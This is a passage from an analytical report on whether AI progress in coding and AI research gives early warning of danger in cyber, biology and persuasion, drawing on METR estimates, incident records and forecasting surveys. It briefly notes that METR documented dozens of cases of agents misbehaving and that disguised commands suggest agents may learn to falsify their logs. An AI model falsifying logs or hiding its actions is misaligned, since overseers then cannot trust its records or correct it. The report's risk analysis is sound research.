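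Going from under 1% to 26% takes at least 4.7 doublings, or one every five or six weeks. The share can't double twice more without passing 100%, so its growth must soon slow whatever happens to the underlying ability. The share also doesn't convert simply into speed. If people led as much work as before and Claude's 26% came on top, the company would be doing 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work it leads matters less. If the models became more generous raters between February and August, part of the rise would not be real.

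Anthropic also says that Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This figure doesn't measure how much time people spend directing and checking Claude, or whether the extra code was worth writing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter as before coding agents, which the company said almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thought too high.

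Surveys like that one deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and added that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. A test of research judgement is more informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The experiment covered single decisions, so it doesn't show whether Claude could direct a whole project.

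### Whether progress sped up

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR then spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

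The two estimates may be compatible. Anthropic compared its speed with an imagined company without AI, and METR compared it with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7, which would make research roughly 1.7 times as fast, still less than double.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on this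 subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

A bellwether should also move before other domains do, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In cyber, AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research at that point, so Claude-led research can't have caused the change, though AI help with coding might have contributed. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. In biology, scores on OpenAI's tests for Critical ability barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. If AI research drives the other domains, as theory suggests, the effect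 isn't yet clear in any of them.

The alarm may also come too late. METR's estimate implies about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in the twelve months before publication. At the four-month doubling time in the warning-time model, two years is six doublings, twice the average lead of three. If the acceleration that began in October 2025 was the alarm, and people learned of it only in November 2026, the target domain would already have crossed its threshold about 93% of the time. A faster internal alarm is possible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But the review appeared nearly four months after that date.

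### Why the order of incidents is biased

An AI capability appears in incident records only after someone uses it successfully and another person traces the evidence to AI and publishes it. Each step takes time, so incidents lag behind capability. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

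The delay also differs by domain. Break-ins happen on computers that record activity, so Hugging Face could use AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, according to Musheno, and disclose the intrusion within days. Outbreak investigators have to identify the pathogen, trace its source and then find out whether a chatbot helped. In persuasion there may be nothing to find, because voters seldom know which conversation changed their minds. The eight-week chatbot trial detected a one-point shift only because researchers had randomly assigned the participants.

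Suppose that models become dangerous in three domains on the same day. The numbers below are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Domain | Harmful uses | Chance that someone traces one to AI and reports it | Average wait for a first report | Chance of no report in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 20 a month | 50% | 3 days | Practically zero |
| Persuasion | 100 a month | 0.1% | 10 months | 30% |
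| Biology | 1 a year | 20% | 5 years | 82% |

Ranking the domains by first report would put cyber years ahead of biology, although by construction neither led. Cyber incidents also came first in the real record, but this kind of bias and a true lead would both produce that order, so it can't show whether cyber actually led.

Companies also affect which incidents become public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and open the worst to outside investigation. Until they do, the public count will depend on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes. OpenAI's 68-day delay suggests that even a company with full logs can be slow to notice what they contain, and the disguised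 commands suggest that agents may learn to falsify the logs.

### What a quiet record can show

A lack of incidents is stronger evidence of safety when a real danger would have produced more of them. With the invented rates above, a month without a reported AI-assisted hack would be strong evidence that models couldn't help hackers. A year without a biological incident would be very weak evidence. Someone who began the year thinking it 50% likely that models had become dangerous in biology should still think it 45% likely at the end. For persuasion, which has a higher rate of reports, the same 50% would fall to 23%.

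A low incident count can also reflect restrictions on access. The absence of a cyber catastrophe that spring did not show how dangerous Mythos Preview was, because Anthropic had kept it from the public. Some sceptics argued that it couldn't be very dangerous because GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on several tests, launched without a catastrophe, but harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was the stronger hacker. Epoch AI expected a big increase in successful attacks if such abilities became widely available and defenders didn't patch faster. In biology, the largest developers have blocked their models from giving much of the relevant help since mid-2025, which could hold down incidents even if the models were able to assist.

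Near misses would give a fairer comparison across domains, since they are more common than disasters. In biology, these might include suspicious DNA orders that suppliers flag, or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In the second Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, but their priorities for biology are mainly uplift studies, data filters and the screening of DNA orders. Shared reporting for cyber alone would improve the evidence on hacking, but it would also make cyber look even further ahead of other domains.

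## Forecasts: which domain experts expected first

People read an order into incident records and threshold ratings after the event, whereas forecasters have to commit before they know which domain will lead. Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are now old enough to check, so they can show whether anyone could have named the leading domain in advance.

### A survey just before the 2025 crossings

The closest thing to a forecast across the risk domains is an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Among other questions, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise each of its four risk ratings by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results.

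| Category | Change in rating | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | OpenAI raised it in early 2025 |
| Cyber | Low to Medium | 60% | OpenAI raised it before April 2025 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 |
| CBRN weapons | Medium to High | 30% | OpenAI raised it in July 2025, under its new framework |

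The three ratings that rose did so in the order of respondents' probabilities, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Autonomy and cyber started at Low, so their next step up was easier. Persuasion and weapons are a fairer comparison because both started at Medium, and respondents thought persuasion more likely to reach High. Weapons reached it, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so it is unknown whether respondents ranked the two correctly.

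On average, the probabilities were no better than guesses. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The three forecasts that Epoch could score got 0.12 for autonomy, 0.16 for cyber and 0.49 for weapons. Their average is 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

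Epoch attributes the forecasting error on weapons to respondents who didn't expect models to give novices meaningful help. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that these respondents may have been right about novices but failed to anticipate that OpenAI would raise the rating as a precaution. Forecasting a rating partly means predicting how a company will act when its tests are inconclusive.

Respondents did better on benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is a human expert's reference score, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where respondents expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62% and it reached 82%. On SWE-bench Verified,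 which tests whether models can fix real faults in Python programs, they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%.

Cyber capability therefore advanced faster than forecast, while ordinary coding advanced more slowly. Part of the error in cyber came from an outdated baseline. Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents a Cybench score of 35%, not knowing during the survey that US government testers had already measured 45%. Epoch adds that many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

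AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, drew on a broader panel of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing each other's reasoning.

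The panel ranked 24 risks by how severe they would be over the five years to late 2030, so the ranking doesn't show which would arrive first. It doesn't separate the risk domains either. One of the top five risks combines cyberattacks with weapons. Another, "dangerous capabilities", includes hacking, weapons design, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation, and the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions. The study supports watching all of these abilities, but it doesn't show whether to watch cyber or biology first.

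### Biology: early on paper, late in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* records the most striking forecasting error in any domain. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them, among other things, when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

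This result suggests that AI capability advances early in biology. The experts had expected most of the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and at least one arrived within months of their answers. Anyone choosing a bellwether on their advice would have rejected biology as too slow. But this was a written test, and the experts may have underestimated how quickly models were learning every subject from text, not just biology.

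The median expert in the study put the 2028 chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had matched the top team of virologists by early 2026, and to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

Those two answers are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all novices can make influenza sounds far more dangerous than one in which a model answers virology questions well, yet the experts gave about the same estimate for both. They may have read the test result as a sign of much broader ability. Or, when the baseline is a fraction of a percent, people may raise it by a few times for any alarming news, however strong the evidence. Either way, the fivefold increase is a poor measure of what the test result means.

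Later estimates didn't rise as the experts had predicted either. After o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters for a study that Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey counted a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The two groups may have differed in ways that hide a change, and some of the second group may not have known about o3. Still, the estimates show no sign of the roughly fivefold rise that experts had said in advance this event should cause. A bellwether is of little use if people don't act on it, or if they decide afterwards that it meant less than they had thought.

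In the second survey, forecasters predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, and this time they overestimated AI's effect. They expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed the core tasks, but it made no measurable difference. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Who forecast the trial | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
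| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know laboratory work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so Parry and colleagues treat the differences between groups as noisy.

The superforecasters' lead doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* describes an earlier tournament in which superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% to the score that models went on to achieve on MATH, a test of competition math problems, and 7.2% to the score on MMLU. Domain experts gave 21.4% and 25%. Superforecasters seem to expect less change than experts do, which made them more accurate about laboratory work, where little changed,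 and less accurate about written tests, where scores rose a great deal. A developer therefore can't rely on the best forecasters in one domain to predict which domain will advance next.

After learning the trial's results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, AI will give novices practical help well after the jumps in AI's hacking ability. However, these forecasts stay close to the last known result, and forecasters who had stayed close to the last known scores on written tests would have missed the rise in those scores.

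### The case for coding first

The best-known forecast that puts coding first is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario about a fictional company whose AI agents first transform programming and research, out of public view. The company then uses the agents to speed up its own AI development. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

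Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the most direct prediction about which domain would come first in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expected AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially quickly at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also thought this order would be good for biosafety, because hacking would force governments to face hard security questions, and they might have rules in place by the time AI could produce biological weapons.

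That is the simplest argument for cyber as a bellwether, and the prediction has held up fairly well, since the public alarms of 2026 were about hacking. But hacking may have alarmed people without being the first dangerous ability to appear. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against weapons misuse before they restricted a model over hacking.

The scenario's authors later turned their reasoning into a mathematical model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

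1. AI systems become able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model estimates the date mainly by extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for growth in computing power and for AI's help with research.
2. AI systems acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. When they match the best human researcher, they reach the milestone of Superhuman AI Researcher.
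3. Automated researchers improve their successors, which become better than people at nearly all mental work.

Coding speeds up the second stage by letting a company run experiments faster, until it runs short of computing power. After that, progress depends on research taste. The third stage includes the link from AI research to every other domain, which matters most for a bellwether, and the project calls its translation from one to the other "very rough". The model has no separate dates for biology, cyber or persuasion. It assumes that coding leads and estimates how long the lead will be, so it isn't evidence that the other domains will follow.

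The length of the warning is also very uncertain. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, gave a 30% chance that less than a year would pass between the Automated Coder and AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything, and a 60% chance that less than three years would pass. Most danger thresholds in other domains lie below that end point, so the warning could be even shorter.

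### How the coding forecasts have fared

The forecasters have revised their dates several times, both earlier and later. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030 when the scenario came out. The table shows later forecasts by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
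|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The forecast moved to later dates in 2025 mostly because of a change in the model rather than new evidence about AI. The revised model assumed that partly automated coding speeds up research less. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the next move mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

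By August the AI Futures Project preferred another method, based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival around May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date moves to late 2027.

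Extending the trends in time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have leaned toward their existing views. The best experimental check on uplift is also no longer reliable. METR measured uplift by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on developers' tasks, but some developers now refuse to take part or withhold tasks they expect AI to speed up, which biases the result downward.

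The scenario's short-term predictions give a better test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Time horizons kept pace with the scenario's central projection, although they fell behind a steeper curve that the authors had published by mistake. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had overestimated the initial speed-up.

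That last result reversed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated, based on METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability below 4%. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

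This is a problem for using coding as a bellwether. The forecasters had followed coding closely and built a model of how it leads to automated research, yet the research speed-up still surprised them. METR's figure covers one company and is very uncertain, so the speed-up may turn out to be less surprising. If the figure holds, coding did come first, as they predicted, but they used it to forecast the research speed-up and got the date wrong.

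Two other arguments suggest why. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, warned that an AI system could master research-coding benchmarks and still be far from doing all of a leading company's coding. In 2025, models passed the expert reference score on RE-Bench and companies kept their engineers, which supports this. Forecasters have also misjudged the differences between coding tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. Its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. That difference is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at four months per doubling. A developer could therefore get quite different warning dates from coding alone, depending on which tasks it used.

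### How far to trust a predicted order

Forecasters can be wrong about every date and still get the order of domains right if they make the same error in each one. For example, if they expect every domain two years too late, the domain they expect first will still come first.

Suppose a forecaster expects cyber to cross its threshold one year before biology, and that the error in each date has a standard deviation of two years. The error in the gap between the dates then has a standard deviation of:

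2 × √(2 × (1 − correlation between the errors))

With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 0.9 years, and biology comes first only 13% of the time. With no correlation, it is 2.8 years, and biology comes first 36% of the time, so the predicted order is only a little more reliable than a coin toss.

Forecasters' errors so far look more independent than shared, though they are too few and too different in kind to give a real correlation. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench. In biology, their forecast for a written test was years too late, and they expected far too much from novices in the laboratory. On this evidence, an expert's belief that cyber will lead biology by a year is a weak reason to postpone preparations in biology.

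Forecasts were most accurate for benchmarks with a public score and a clear recent trend, and less accurate for company ratings and laboratory results. They may therefore be good enough to predict when a bellwether's warning will come, but that is less useful than knowing what will follow it.

Conditional questions would test whether forecasters think a crossing in one domain makes a crossing in another more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how the risk of an epidemic would change if a model passed a biology test. Researchers could ask the same people for the chance that a model reaches a Critical rating in biology within a year, and then for that chance if a model had just reached Critical in cyber. If the two answers are close, the forecasters don't believe that cyber is a bellwether for biology, even if they expect cyber to reach Critical first. If the second is much higher,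 researchers can record it before the next crossing and score it a year later.
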